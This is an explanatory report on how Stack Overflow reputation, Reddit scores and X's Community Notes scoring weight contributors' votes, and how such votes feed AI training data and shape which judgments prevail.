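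| Points | Power | Upvotes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Upvoting | 2 |
| 125 | Downvoting | 13 |
| 2,000 | Editing other people's posts without review | 200 |
| 3,000 | Voting to close or reopen questions | 300 |
| 10,000 | Seeing deleted posts and using moderator tools | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | Voting to delete answers with negative scores | 2,000 |

Unlike WikiTrust, Stack Overflow counts everyone's vote equally, so a contributor with 200,000 points adds as much to an answer's score as one with 15. The contributor with 200,000 points still has more influence because they can also help close the question, which stops anyone from adding new answers. This extra influence doesn't show up in a count of votes per person.

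Stack Overflow has recently relaxed some of its lower thresholds. It introduced "free votes" for people who don't yet have enough points to vote (Stack Overflow, 2025). It described these as a new kind of vote for learning how the site works, so they may not have the full effect of ordinary votes. It also opened its public chat rooms, which used to require 20 points, to every registered user (Stack Overflow, 2026). The thresholds for closing and deleting have more effect on what stays on the site.

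### How a lead grows

Answering quickly, ideally first, is one of the best ways to collect points, according to earlier work cited in *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (May, Wachs and Hannak, 2018). An early answer has more time to attract votes, and votes make it easier for later visitors to find.

Old posts also keep earning points without further work. In 2010 the company cut the reward for a question upvote from 10 points to 5, complaining that a few people had built up sizeable reputations from a trickle of votes on the hundreds or thousands of questions they had asked. In 2019 it reversed the cut and recalculated every score as if question upvotes had always earned 10 points (Stack Overflow, *We're Rewarding the Question Askers*, 2019). It expected about 2.4 million people to gain points. Someone with 400 old question upvotes and nothing else would have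 gone from about 2,000 points to 4,000 and gained the power to close questions.

Recognition makes people contribute more. In an experiment on 12,182 contributors, most of them fairly new or not very active, Jiang (2025), *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, gave about half a single anonymous upvote. Within three weeks, 30.5% of those upvoted had posted another answer, compared with 26.1% of the rest. They also judged other people's posts more often, and the share who cast at least one downvote rose by about a fifth. The quality of their answers held steady.

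The upvote had the largest effect on people with low or moderate reputations, so upvoting newcomers could widen the pool of regular contributors. But activity was already very unequal. Contributors in the experiment had written a median of 4 answers and a mean of about 18, so the less active half had written at most about 11% of the group's answers.

In a simulation based on the experiment, Jiang also found that the share of people willing to contribute fell to 26% of its normal level when the appeal of recognition was removed, but only to 84% when the appeal of privileges was removed. If that is right, the site could distribute privileges differently without losing many answers, though the estimate comes from people who mostly had few privileges to lose.

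Badges, which the site awards for particular achievements, also influence what people do. May and colleagues cite evidence that badges motivate contributors, but Jiang cites a study by Goes and colleagues in which people contributed less once they had earned a reward.

IEEE Computer Society's *A Question (and an Answer) about Expertise in the Stack Overflow Universe* (2023) describes research on more than 93,000 high-reputation contributors, which concluded that points are not always a good guide to expertise. Someone can earn 3,000 points by quickly answering common beginners' questions, and then vote to close a specialist's question.

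Closing and deleting questions can also affect AI training data. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* that Stack Exchange's public question database leaves out deleted questions. A developer who builds a dataset from it can see how people voted on the remaining questions, but not what high-reputation contributors removed.

### Askers, answerers and the gender gap

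Choosing which work earns points can favor one group over another, even when every vote counts the same. May and colleagues compared 10,571 women and 10,571 men with at least 100 points each, inferring gender from usernames and locations. The men averaged 1,703 points and the women 942. On average, the men had written about twice as many answers (39.8 against 19.5), while the women had asked more questions (16.4 against 13.5).

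At the time, an upvote on a question earned half as many points as one on an answer. When the researchers recalculated the scores with equal rewards, the women's average rose from 55% to 71% of the men's, and the median woman went from 27% below the median man to 16% above him.

The unequal rewards explain only part of the gap. Men also earned more for each additional answer, even after the researchers controlled for length of membership and subject matter. About 11% of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, remained unexplained and might reflect discrimination. The gender labels were also imperfect. A manual check confirmed 96% of those for men but only 84% of those for women.

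In 2010, the company justified giving answerers more points by arguing that answers have more intrinsic value and that askers already benefit from getting their questions answered. May and colleagues reply that there would be no answer without the question, and that a good question can draw out several useful answers.

When the company restored equal rewards for questions and answers a year after the study, it said it wanted to celebrate people who ask good questions. The change probably narrowed the score gap between typical men and women. It probably did less to change who can close and delete posts, because men were still overrepresented among the top scorers when the researchers recalculated the scores.

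### Turning votes into preference pairs

For the extra stage of reward-model training in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic turned Stack Exchange votes, Reddit scores and reverted Wikipedia edits into preference data in four steps:

1. Score every Stack Exchange answer. Take the base-2 logarithm of one plus its net upvotes, round to the nearest whole number, and add 1 if the asker accepted it. An answer with more downvotes than upvotes gets −1.
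2. Form pairs of a better and a worse text. On Stack Exchange and Reddit, the one with the higher score is better. On Wikipedia, the version an editor restored is better than the vandalized one.
3. Split each pair into two comparisons. In one, the better text with the label "good" should beat the same text with the label "bad". In the other, the worse text with the label "bad" should beat the same text with the label "good".
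4. Train the reward model on these comparisons, then train it further on a smaller dataset for the task at hand, such as annotators' choices between summaries.

The datasets for the extra stage typically contained millions of pairs, while those for the final step had thousands or tens of thousands.

The logarithm in step 1 keeps very popular answers from scoring far above the rest, but it gives askers a lot of influence. An answer with 1,000 upvotes scores 10, and so does an accepted answer with 500. The asker's acceptance therefore makes up for 500 missing upvotes. An accepted answer is only the one the asker found most helpful, as Jiang points out, and may not be the best. When answers have few votes, a single voter can have as much influence as the asker, because an answer with one upvote beats an answer with none.

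Because of step 3, the model doesn't learn the voters' rankings directly. Askell and colleagues found that these good-or-bad comparisons usually prepared a model for later tasks better than rankings did. They suspected that rankings taught preferences the model then had to unlearn. If so, forum voters' finer preferences may matter less than their rough sense of which text is good. But the split also means that a decent answer enters the training data as "bad" if it lost to a better one.

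The researchers tested the reward models on seven tasks: choosing between summaries, completing everyday descriptions sensibly, and five sets of ethical judgments. When trained on only 500 pairs from the new task, models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did significantly better if they had first gone through the extra stage of training on votes. Smaller models did not seem to benefit. The gains were clearest when data for the new task was scarce.

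Most of the people who cast those votes were judging answers about code or comments in a Reddit thread, and didn't know they were helping prepare a model to learn ethics. Because the developer needs fewer choices from annotators after training on the votes, each remaining annotator makes a larger share of the final choices.

### Reddit scores as a filter

OpenAI had already used Reddit scores to select training data. In 2019 it trained GPT-2, an early language model, on about 8 million web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. Voting on Reddit doesn't require a reputation, and a post normally starts with one point, so two more upvotes were enough to include a page if nobody downvoted the post.

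GPT-3 was trained partly on an expanded version of this collection, which made up about 4% of the available text but 22% of the text used in training. Some very small groups of voters therefore helped choose more than a fifth of GPT-3's training text, although there were thousands of such groups and no single one could have had much effect.

This filter favored pages that interested Reddit's users, whether or not the pages were accurate. Unlike Stack Overflow, whose thresholds limit who may judge, Reddit let almost anyone vote, but a page could be included only if somebody on Reddit had linked to it.

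Less is known about current models. Stack Overflow says its "human-validated content" helps to train and improve AI models, in a reply to reports of its decline that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces. The company also sells licenses to this material, which an advertisement on Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) describes as "decades of verified, technical knowledge". It announced partnerships with Google and OpenAI in 2024.

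Votes and acceptances are a large part of what makes the content "validated", so buyers are paying partly for the judgments of the site's contributors. It is not publicly known how much developers use the votes themselves to select or rank answers.

### Fewer people to vote

New judgments now arrive far more slowly. According to Cornelißen, the public database contains 207,169 questions from March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 109,120 from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It contains 4,166 from December 2025 and 969 from September 2026, a fall of more than 99% since ChatGPT's release. The true fall is probably steeper, because the database omits deleted questions and older questions have had longer to be deleted.

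The number of questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't be the only cause of the decline. Many programmers blame the quick closing of questions and a harsh tone towards beginners. If they are right, contributors who used their powers to keep the site tidy also drove away people who might have earned those powers next, much as Wikipedia's defenses against vandalism discouraged well-meaning newcomers. But chatbots probably explain much of the fall from about 100,000 questions a month at the end of 2022 to fewer than 20,000 two years later.

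Experienced contributors are leaving as well. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found high-reputation ones withdrawing at an accelerating rate. The company gives a more hopeful account. In its 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking harder questions and using the site to check AI answers.

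The thresholds have not fallen as the site has shrunk, so they are hard for newcomers to reach. If every new question drew one answer and every answer got one upvote, the answers to March 2014's questions would have earned about 2.07 million points, enough to give 690 people the 3,000 points needed to close questions. The answers to September 2026's questions would have earned 9,690 points, enough for three people. Contributors from the busy years keep their points and can still earn more from votes on their old answers. Unless they leave too, they will hold most of the power to close and delete posts for a long time.

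The decline doesn't erase old votes, so a model trained on the whole archive still learns from the votes of a very large crowd. The problem is greater for new programming tools, because only the remaining contributors can judge questions about them. With so few voters, a single upvote or acceptance will more often decide which answer counts as better in a dataset like Anthropic's.

Those contributors are also judging a wider range of questions. For most of its history, the site closed questions of opinion, which kept many disputes about taste out of the record. In February 2026, it opened such questions to all users (Stack Overflow, 2026). The question of which of two tools is more pleasant to use has no single right answer, and a vote by a few long-standing members may be weak evidence of what other programmers prefer.

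AI agents may soon do some of the checking. The company has launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate service where AI agents share and verify solutions. For code that either runs or fails, this could replace some of the lost human effort. On questions of taste, however, a developer who trained a model on the agents' verdicts would be training it on the preferences of earlier models.

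## Community Notes: how raters are scored and what it does to dissent

Community Notes contributors rate one another's notes on possibly misleading posts. X shows a note to the public only if its bridging algorithm finds support for it among people who usually disagree. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, every upvote raises an answer's score, whoever casts it. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers says the team couldn't simply add up votes, because they had to guard against manipulation and both the ratings and the code are public.

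X also scores raters by how often their ratings match the results, and ignores ratings from those who score too low. That may discourage the open disagreement that a bridging algorithm needs.

### How a note gets shown

The algorithm turns a rating of "helpful" into 1, "somewhat helpful" into 0.5 and "not helpful" into 0. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the basic model, which predicts rater u's rating of note n as

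μ + h_u + i_n + f_u × g_n.

- μ is the general level of all ratings.
- h_u is the rater's generosity, or how readily they call any note helpful.
- f_u is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints and g_n is the note's position. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note's own helpfulness, the approval that the other terms don't explain.

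The algorithm infers the scale of viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without being told who is on the left or the right. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings at once, with a penalty for large values. *Community Notes by X*, which describes the method, explains that the penalties are uneven, so the algorithm attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint. A note gets a high i_n only if people like it more than their viewpoints would predict.

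If i_n is at least 0.4, the note becomes Helpful and X displays it under the post. The note becomes Not Helpful if i_n is below −0.05. Notes with scores in between stay hidden and need more ratings.

A simplified case shows why i_n measures approval across viewpoints. Suppose μ is 0.5, raters are equally generous and form two camps at +1 and −1, and there are no penalties. Then i_n is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.5.

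| Note | Approval in one camp | Approval in the other | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0 | No |
| B | 100% | 60% | 0.30 | No |
| C | 100% | 80% | 0.40 | Yes |
| D | 95% | 95% | 0.45 | Yes |

The size of the camps doesn't affect i_n in this example. If 90 people from one camp approve of note A and 10 from the other reject it, i_n is still 0, even though 90% of the ratings are favorable. The separation is less clean with real penalties and a spread of viewpoints.

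After allowing for generosity and viewpoint, this basic model gives every rater the same influence on i_n. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point to a weakness in how it handles newcomers. The penalties keep a new rater's f_u near zero until there is enough evidence to move it, so the model treats a partisan with few ratings as a neutral rater, whose approval especially helps a note.

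### Who counts in the second round

X fits the model twice. The first round gives each note a provisional status, which X uses to score the raters. The second round includes only ratings from people who scored well enough. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a 2024 copy of X's documentation, the rater score is

(s − 10h) / t.

Here t is the number of valid ratings the person has made, s is the number of those that matched the note's eventual status, and h is the number of times the person rated an extremely abusive note helpful. A rating is normally valid if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had any status, and if the note later became Helpful or Not Helpful. X releases ratings after 48 hours, so the time limits stop people from improving their scores by copying results they can look up.

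To count in the second round, a person needs at least ten ratings, at least one valid rating and a score of at least 0.66. Out of 40 valid ratings, someone with 30 matches scores 0.75 and counts, while someone with 25 scores 0.625 and doesn't. If the person with 30 matches also rated one abusive note helpful, their score would drop to (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5, and they would no longer count. At the same rate of matches, they would need about 112 valid ratings in total to get back to 0.66, so the penalty hurts occasional raters far more than frequent ones.

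People who write notes must meet two more conditions. They need at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one, and their notes must have an average score of at least 0.05. An excellent rater who has written four Helpful notes and one Not Helpful note would lose their influence over other people's notes, while a rater who never writes notes doesn't face this risk.

Some of these rules have changed since 2024. A copy of the Community Notes scoring code stored in August 2025 has the same formula, but the penalty for approving an abusive note now starts at 10 and rises with the severity of the abuse, so it is 20 at twice the minimum severity. Further changes are likely, because public comments published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, mention that X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025.

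The second round weights raters bluntly, counting each one fully or not at all. But this form of consensus scoring penalizes minorities less than Dawid and Skene's method does. A note that one camp loves and the other hates, like note A, usually gets neither status, so taking a side on it doesn't lower anyone's score. Raters lose points mainly for disagreeing with results that both camps broadly supported.

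That protection is incomplete. Note C becomes Helpful although a fifth of one camp rejects it. If all valid ratings were on notes like C, raters in the unanimous camp would always match the result, and raters in the other camp would match it 80% of the time on average. Both averages are above the 0.66 cutoff, but if each rater had only ten valid ratings, about 12% of the second camp would fall below it by chance, and none of the first. A rater can also dissent for reasons unrelated to the two camps, such as knowing that a popular note is based on a misreading of a medical trial, and the score counts that as an ordinary mismatch.

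### The rule of September 2022

A separate score, Rating Impact, determines who may write notes. Twitter (now X) introduced it when Community Notes was still called Birdwatch, and described it in *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes*. New contributors would start at zero and could write notes only after reaching five, by correctly identifying notes that became Helpful or Not Helpful. Writers lose the right if at least three of their last five notes end up Not Helpful, according to the rule Alimohammadi and colleagues cite.

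Twitter wanted people to rate thoughtfully before they wrote anything, but Alimohammadi and colleagues suspected that people would start rating notes the way they expected others to. They used public data to reconstruct each contributor's weekly position on the viewpoint scale and compared the months before and after October 1, 2022.

Researchers found that the share of raters on the smaller side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained also moved closer to the center on average, though the reported margins of error overlap heavily.

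A second comparison followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the cutoff. The correlation between how closely a rater's viewpoint matched a note's and how that person rated the note fell from 0.79 before the cutoff to 0.53 after it, so viewpoint predicted their ratings much less well.

Minority raters also changed what they rated. Among about 1,050 people who were active before the change, the share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's, with a wide uncertainty range of under 1 point to about 14. Their total number of ratings did not fall, and may have risen, so they seem to have moved to safer subjects rather than lost interest. Assigning notes to randomly sampled raters would make this avoidance harder.

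The researchers made rough judgments about which notes were controversial. They counted notes about the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and notes about climate as uncontroversial. Their main topic classifier left 64% of notes without a topic, and when it and a language model both assigned one, they agreed only about 11% of the time. But controversial notes also fell behind others in reaching Helpful status when the researchers sorted notes by how far their g_n was from zero, a method that doesn't use topics.

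### What else changed that autumn

Twitter introduced Rating Impact while much else about the program and the company was changing. The announcement also promised larger groups of new contributors and wider visibility for notes. Digital Trends' *More Twitter users to soon see fact check notes on tweets* (2022) dates it to September 7 and reports that half of US users would begin to see Helpful notes. In early October the company opened the notes to everyone in the US, as Poynter (2022) reported. Elon Musk bought Twitter at the end of that month, the US held midterm elections in November, and notes became visible worldwide in December. According to Gizmodo, after the renaming the company also adjusted the algorithm to catch more low-quality notes and restricted people who often wrote them.

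The company had also relaxed its criteria for Helpful status at about the time of the new rule. The study found that the share of posts whose first note became Helpful rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on other topics. Relaxed criteria help notes that had narrowly missed Helpful status, and notes on undisputed subjects may be more likely to be among them, so the gap could have widened even if nobody had changed how they rated.

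Expansion is a problem for the findings about viewpoint, because a person's position on the scale depends on everyone else's ratings. In the researchers' main reconstruction, about 31% of early contributors were on the minority side in the autumn, compared with about 50% of those who joined between October and January. An influx of people with such a different mix of views, rating different notes, could shift the estimated positions of contributors whose opinions hadn't changed.

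The researchers tried to deal with this by comparing the two groups over the following months. The early group's minority share fell by 6.6 points and the newcomers' by only 0.8, which suggests that people who had known the old system were adapting to the new one. But both measurements date from after the rule took effect. When the researchers used part of X's 2025 code for the reconstruction, the early group's share fell by only 3.0 points.

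The sale is even harder to rule out as an explanation. Comparing minority raters with everyone else removes the effect of events that influenced both groups equally, but a new owner with strong political views may well have influenced the two groups differently.

One result points away from conformity. The basic model's error in predicting the following week's ratings rose by 76% after the rule. Alimohammadi and colleagues count this as a sign of strategic rating, but if raters were all aiming at the same expected result, their ratings should generally become easier to predict, unless their guesses about that result varied wildly. The arrival of many new raters and topics would explain the rise at least as well.

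The company had probably scored raters on their agreement with results before this rule. The documentation for the rater score has different rules for notes created before and after May 18, 2022, which suggests that some scoring of this kind already existed. Rating Impact added a visible number and a reward for raising it.

So contributors' behavior very likely changed, but the study can't show how much of the change the rule caused. A better test would compare people just short of the five points needed to write notes with people well past that threshold, who had less to gain from guessing the result. If the rule caused the conformity, the first group should conform more.

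The same numbers could also mean that raters are setting their opinions aside. Twitter wanted raters to recognize notes that people on the other side would find useful. A rater who stops approving every note that favors their camp and starts checking the sources will drift towards the center, and their viewpoint will predict their ratings less well. The data would look much the same if raters were hiding their opinions.

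### What conformity would do to the bridge

If dissenters are hiding their opinions, this harms other people too. Note B has 100% approval in one camp and 60% in the other, and with an i_n of 0.3 it should stay hidden. Suppose half of its objectors expect it to succeed and rate it helpful anyway. Approval in their camp rises to 80%, i_n reaches 0.4, and X displays the note as one that both sides endorse.

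Alimohammadi and colleagues model this by treating each rating as a blend of the rater's own view and the result they expect, with more weight on the expected result when a note is controversial. They prove that the estimate of i_n will then be wrong for at least some notes, however many people rate them, because the additional raters also shift their ratings toward the result they expect. The estimated minority also shrinks, since people mildly on its side can end up on the majority's side of the scale.

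The proof doesn't depend on the disputed events of 2022, but it assumes that raters conform, and nobody has measured how much they do. Stronger incentives would presumably increase conformity. One comment to the Oversight Board recommends contributor levels and personal statistics to keep people active. If those depended on matching the final result, they would give raters another reason to guess it.

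### Rewarding stability

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to stop scoring agreement with the result and to weight people by how steady their ratings are, given their viewpoint:

1. Fit the basic model and compute the residual of every rating, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one.
2. For each rater, average the squares of the residuals. This is the rater's variance.
3. Fit the model again, multiplying each person's effect on the fit by 1 divided by their variance.

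Someone whose ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.1 gets a weight of 100, and someone whose ratings typically differ by 0.3 gets about 11. A consistent dissenter can get a high weight, because the model already uses f_u to predict the dissent. The researchers prove that if everyone rates honestly and the model is right, no other set of weights gives more precise estimates of i_n in very large samples. They leave open whether the new weights would stop people from rating strategically.

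On about a year of ratings up to June 2024, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. The median probably fell much more because the method mainly improved predictions that were already fairly accurate, while the large errors remained. The comparison was with the basic model, without X's filter on low-scoring raters, so it doesn't show an improvement on the complete system.

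More importantly, the purpose of Community Notes isn't to predict ratings. A strict partisan is very easy to predict, and so is someone who rates everything helpful, since h_u accounts for that habit completely. Goyal and colleagues make this objection to the whole family of methods and tested it on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. They computed a similar stability weight for each rater, adjusted for how unpredictable each note was, and found that the weight rose sharply with how extreme the rater's viewpoint was. People with moderate or unusual combinations of views lost influence because they fit a single scale badly.

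Suppose ten people rate a note. For nine of them, the approval left over after allowing for generosity and viewpoint is 0.45. For the tenth, who rates purely by camp, it is zero. With equal weights the average is 0.405, just enough for X to show the note. But if the partisan's typical error is 0.1 and everyone else's is 0.3, the partisan gets nine times the weight of any other rater, which is half the total. The average then falls to 0.225, too low for X to show the note, and the effective number of raters drops from 10 to 3.6.

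Stability weighting therefore protects consistent minorities, as its designers intended, but partly by protecting consistent partisans in every camp. It also gives raters a new reason to be predictable, since the safest way to keep a high weight would be to vote with their camp every time.

### Rewarding attention to quality

Goyal and colleagues' own method, Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization (QS-MF), from April 2026, adds one number per rater to the basic model. In the notation used above, the predicted rating becomes

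μ + h_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × g_n,

where ρ_u measures how strongly a person's ratings respond to a note's helpfulness once generosity and viewpoint are out of the way. X's basic model is the special case in which everyone's ρ_u is 1. A partisan's leftover ratings have little to do with i_n, so their ρ_u drops and they lose influence over it. If the partisan in the example had a ρ_u of 0.48 and the others stayed at 1, the estimate would be about 0.44 and X would show the note.

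Most people's influence would hardly change. The median ρ_u was 1.01, and 98% of raters fell between 0.48 and 1.45. If everyone rated equally often, these weights would lower the effective number of raters by only a few percent. Average weights were similar on the two sides of the viewpoint scale, at 0.98 and 1.01, and there was only a weak tendency for extreme raters to get lower weights.

The main gain is speed. On notes that eventually drew at least 200 ratings, QS-MF needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the basic model to reach the same accuracy. Faster decisions would be valuable because notes help most when they appear early. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it took around 48 hours.

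"Accuracy" in that test means closeness to the method's own later estimate, so a method that settled quickly on the wrong answer would also have done well. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a simulation in which they knew every note's true helpfulness. When 30% of raters voted by camp, answered at random or always gave the same answer, QS-MF's error was 26% lower than the basic model's. But the simulation included no experts who were right when others were wrong, so it couldn't show what would happen to them.

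They also simulated organized attacks on the real data, in which groups of 10 to 80 established raters from one side gave the lowest rating to well-liked notes from the other. The targeted notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less under QS-MF than under the basic model. QS-MF therefore reduces the damage from such campaigns but doesn't prevent them, and a patient group could rate honestly for months to gain influence before attacking.

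The three formulas for scoring raters would treat some familiar types of rater quite differently. The entries show what each formula implies, assuming that Helpful notes come from both camps.

| Rater | X's 0.66 cutoff | Stability weighting | QS-MF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful member of the smaller camp | Usually counts | Keeps influence | Keeps influence |
| Strict partisan | Probably excluded | Gains influence | Loses influence |
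| Rates everything helpful | Counts if two-thirds of decided notes become Helpful | Gains influence | Loses influence |
| Specialist who often sees errors that both camps miss | Excluded | Loses influence | Loses influence unless others come round |

The specialist is the hard case for all of them. Goyal and colleagues respond to the objection that ρ_u only measures conformity by saying that the model attributes political disagreement to viewpoint and doesn't penalize it. They also say that an expert's ρ_u will be high once later ratings prove the expert right. Their response is fair for political disagreement, but the claim about experts assumes that later raters learn what the expert knew. If they never do, the model can't distinguish the expert from someone who rates at random.

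QS-MF doesn't remove the incentive to guess the consensus either. A rater's influence still depends on tracking an estimate that everyone's ratings produce, so a rater who wants more influence has reason to predict the cross-party consensus. That is a better target than a bare majority, but the pressure is the same kind that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe. Neither team has tested its method on people who know they are being scored by it, which would take an experiment on the live system. X publishes the data and code that made both studies possible and invites ideas for alternative scoring, though only outside its core algorithm.

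Anyone adopting QS-MF would also have to decide how much influence to give new raters. Goyal and colleagues start everyone at a ρ_u of 1, so new raters have full influence until their record suggests otherwise. It takes many ratings to estimate this responsiveness reliably. When the researchers split each person's ratings in half and estimated it from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. They mention the option of starting everyone at 0 and making them earn their influence. That would make new accounts useless to an attacker, but notes would take longer to appear, and even more influence would go to the small group of people who already rate the most.

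## Community Notes: how few people decide the outcome

Community Notes contributors choose which notes to rate and how many. Some rate thousands, while most rate only a few. X's basic model treats raters much alike, but the busiest take part in far more decisions than anyone else.

### How unequally people rate

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, counted about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people between January 2021 and December 2025. About 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings, an average of roughly 570 each, compared with 35 for everyone else. The Gini coefficient was 0.78 for the whole period. For individual years, it rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023, then was 0.79 in both 2024 and 2025. These figures suggest that inequality levelled off after the early growth, although the paper's conclusion describes a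 shrinking core of active raters.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) calculated a lower Gini of 0.718 from a later release of the data, which contained 212.9 million ratings up to June 2026. The busiest 1% of raters gave 23.1% of the ratings, and the busiest 10% gave 61.5%.

The two Ginis probably differ mostly because the researchers counted different people. Andreou and Sirivianos kept only the 1.07 million people with at least ten ratings, and leaving out the least active people makes ratings look more evenly spread. Adding back about 300,000 people with almost no ratings would raise their Gini to 0.78. That number of people is plausible, because Nudo and colleagues counted about 230,000 more raters than Andreou and Sirivianos did, half a year earlier.

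Many people can share influence even when the Gini is high. The busiest 1% of Community Notes raters are about 10,700 people, who gave around 4,600 ratings each on average. Based on the published shares, the effective number of raters is at most about 150,000. The true number must be lower because raters within the top 1% also differ in how much they rate, but even a small fraction of 150,000 would be far above the upper limit of 31 for Anthropic's early preference data.

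Few people decide whether any one note counts as helpful. Among notes with at least five ratings, the median number of ratings was 37. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* reports that, since March 2025, a note has needed at least ten ratings from people with different points of view to count as helpful.

Notes in small languages receive even fewer ratings. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, and X displayed 7.8% of these notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The gap disappeared when Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, which suggests that X displayed a smaller share of Greek notes mainly because too few people rated them.

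### A few prolific writers

Raters can only choose among notes that somebody has written, so writers influence which posts get corrected and how. Their notes tend to reflect their own views. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes fell on the same side of the political scale as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi et al., 2025) examined about 1.8 million notes written up to July 2025. The top 1% of writers produced 28% of them, and the top 10% produced 58%. The squares of the writers' shares add up to 0.000878, the same concentration as if about 1,140 people had each written an equal number of notes. That is about 0.5% of the 227,702 writers that *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2025) counted by January 2025.

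One account distorts the effective number of contributors. Mohammadi and colleagues found a contributor, apparently automated, that had written 33,186 notes warning about cryptocurrency scams and accounts impersonating others. If it had the same total in the larger dataset, it would make up nearly two-fifths of the sum of squared shares. Without that account, the effective number would be about 1,800. The measure ignores what notes are about, so it would treat an equally prolific political commentator the same way.

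Notes have become more evenly spread among each month's writers. The monthly Gini coefficient was above 0.6 in 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 0.5 from late 2023. The figure for the whole period is higher, at 0.68, partly because people who write for years accumulate far more notes than those who write once and leave. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024.

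The writers of displayed notes are a somewhat narrower group. An early version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* reports that the top 1% of writers wrote 32% of helpful notes in 2024. The latest version, with data from 2024 to June 2026, puts their share at 36% and finds that the top 7.5% wrote half. It doesn't say whether this count excludes the AI writers that X has since admitted, so the increase may not mean that notes by humans come from a smaller share of writers.

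| What people did | Data up to | Gini | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated notes (Nudo and colleagues) | December 2025 | 0.78 | Not reported | Not reported; top 20% gave 80% |
| Rated notes, people with ten or more ratings (Andreou and Sirivianos) | June 2026 | 0.718 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Wrote notes (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues) | July 2025 | 0.679 | 28.2% | 58.4% |
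| Wrote helpful notes since 2024 (*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*) | June 2026 | Not reported | 36% | Not reported; top 7.5% wrote 50% |

The program has also shrunk. Indicator (2025), a publication that covers online deception, reports that contributors wrote 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The number of people writing notes each month fell by only 8.4%, so the average active author wrote about a fifth fewer notes.

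Rejection may be driving writers away, but the evidence is weak. The early version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* compared newcomers whose first note barely reached the score needed for display with those whose first note barely missed it. The first group was about 5 percentage points more likely to write again. A revised analysis puts the difference at 9.6 points, with a margin of error from −3 to 24, so there may be no effect.

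### Running the algorithm without the busiest raters

People who give many ratings don't necessarily have much influence, because they may mostly agree with everyone else. Nudo and colleagues tested their influence directly with X's published code:

1. Run the algorithm on all the ratings to get a baseline. X normally locks a note's status after two weeks, so the researchers removed the lock to let every status change.
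2. Delete all ratings by the 10 most active raters, keep the notes and the algorithm the same, and run it again.
3. Repeat without the top 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 raters.
4. For each status, count the notes that have it in both the new run and the baseline, and divide by the number that have it in at least one of them. This is the overlap.

Without the top ten raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, lost Helpful status. Another 7,768 notes lost Not Helpful status, a larger proportion because fewer notes have that status. Without the top 10,000 raters, the overlap with the original list was lowest for notes rated Not Helpful, at 69%. This is a less drastic change than it may sound, because two lists of 100 notes with 82 in common have an overlap of about 69%.

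Ten thousand people are 0.77% of 1.3 million raters. The preprint gives the figure as about 0.0077%, and its other percentages for these groups are also too small by a factor of 100. The group is extremely active and, judging by Andreou and Sirivianos's figures, probably supplied about a fifth of all ratings.

Deleting a fifth of the ratings would change many results no matter who had given them. The penalties in X's model pull a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings, so losing ratings can take a note from just above the 0.4 needed for display to below it. To test whether it matters who the busiest raters are, researchers would have to delete an equal number of ratings by other people, ideally on the same notes, and compare the results. The preprint, an earlier version of a paper for the security conference ESORICS 2026, describes no such comparison. Its results show how much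 X relies on the busiest raters, but other people doing the same amount of rating might have reached the same verdicts.

Loss of data is probably a smaller problem in the run without the top ten raters, who can hardly have given a large share of the 184 million ratings. But many displayed notes lose their status anyway. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed up to mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. If so many notes are close to the threshold for display, removing any ten busy raters could push some of them below it.

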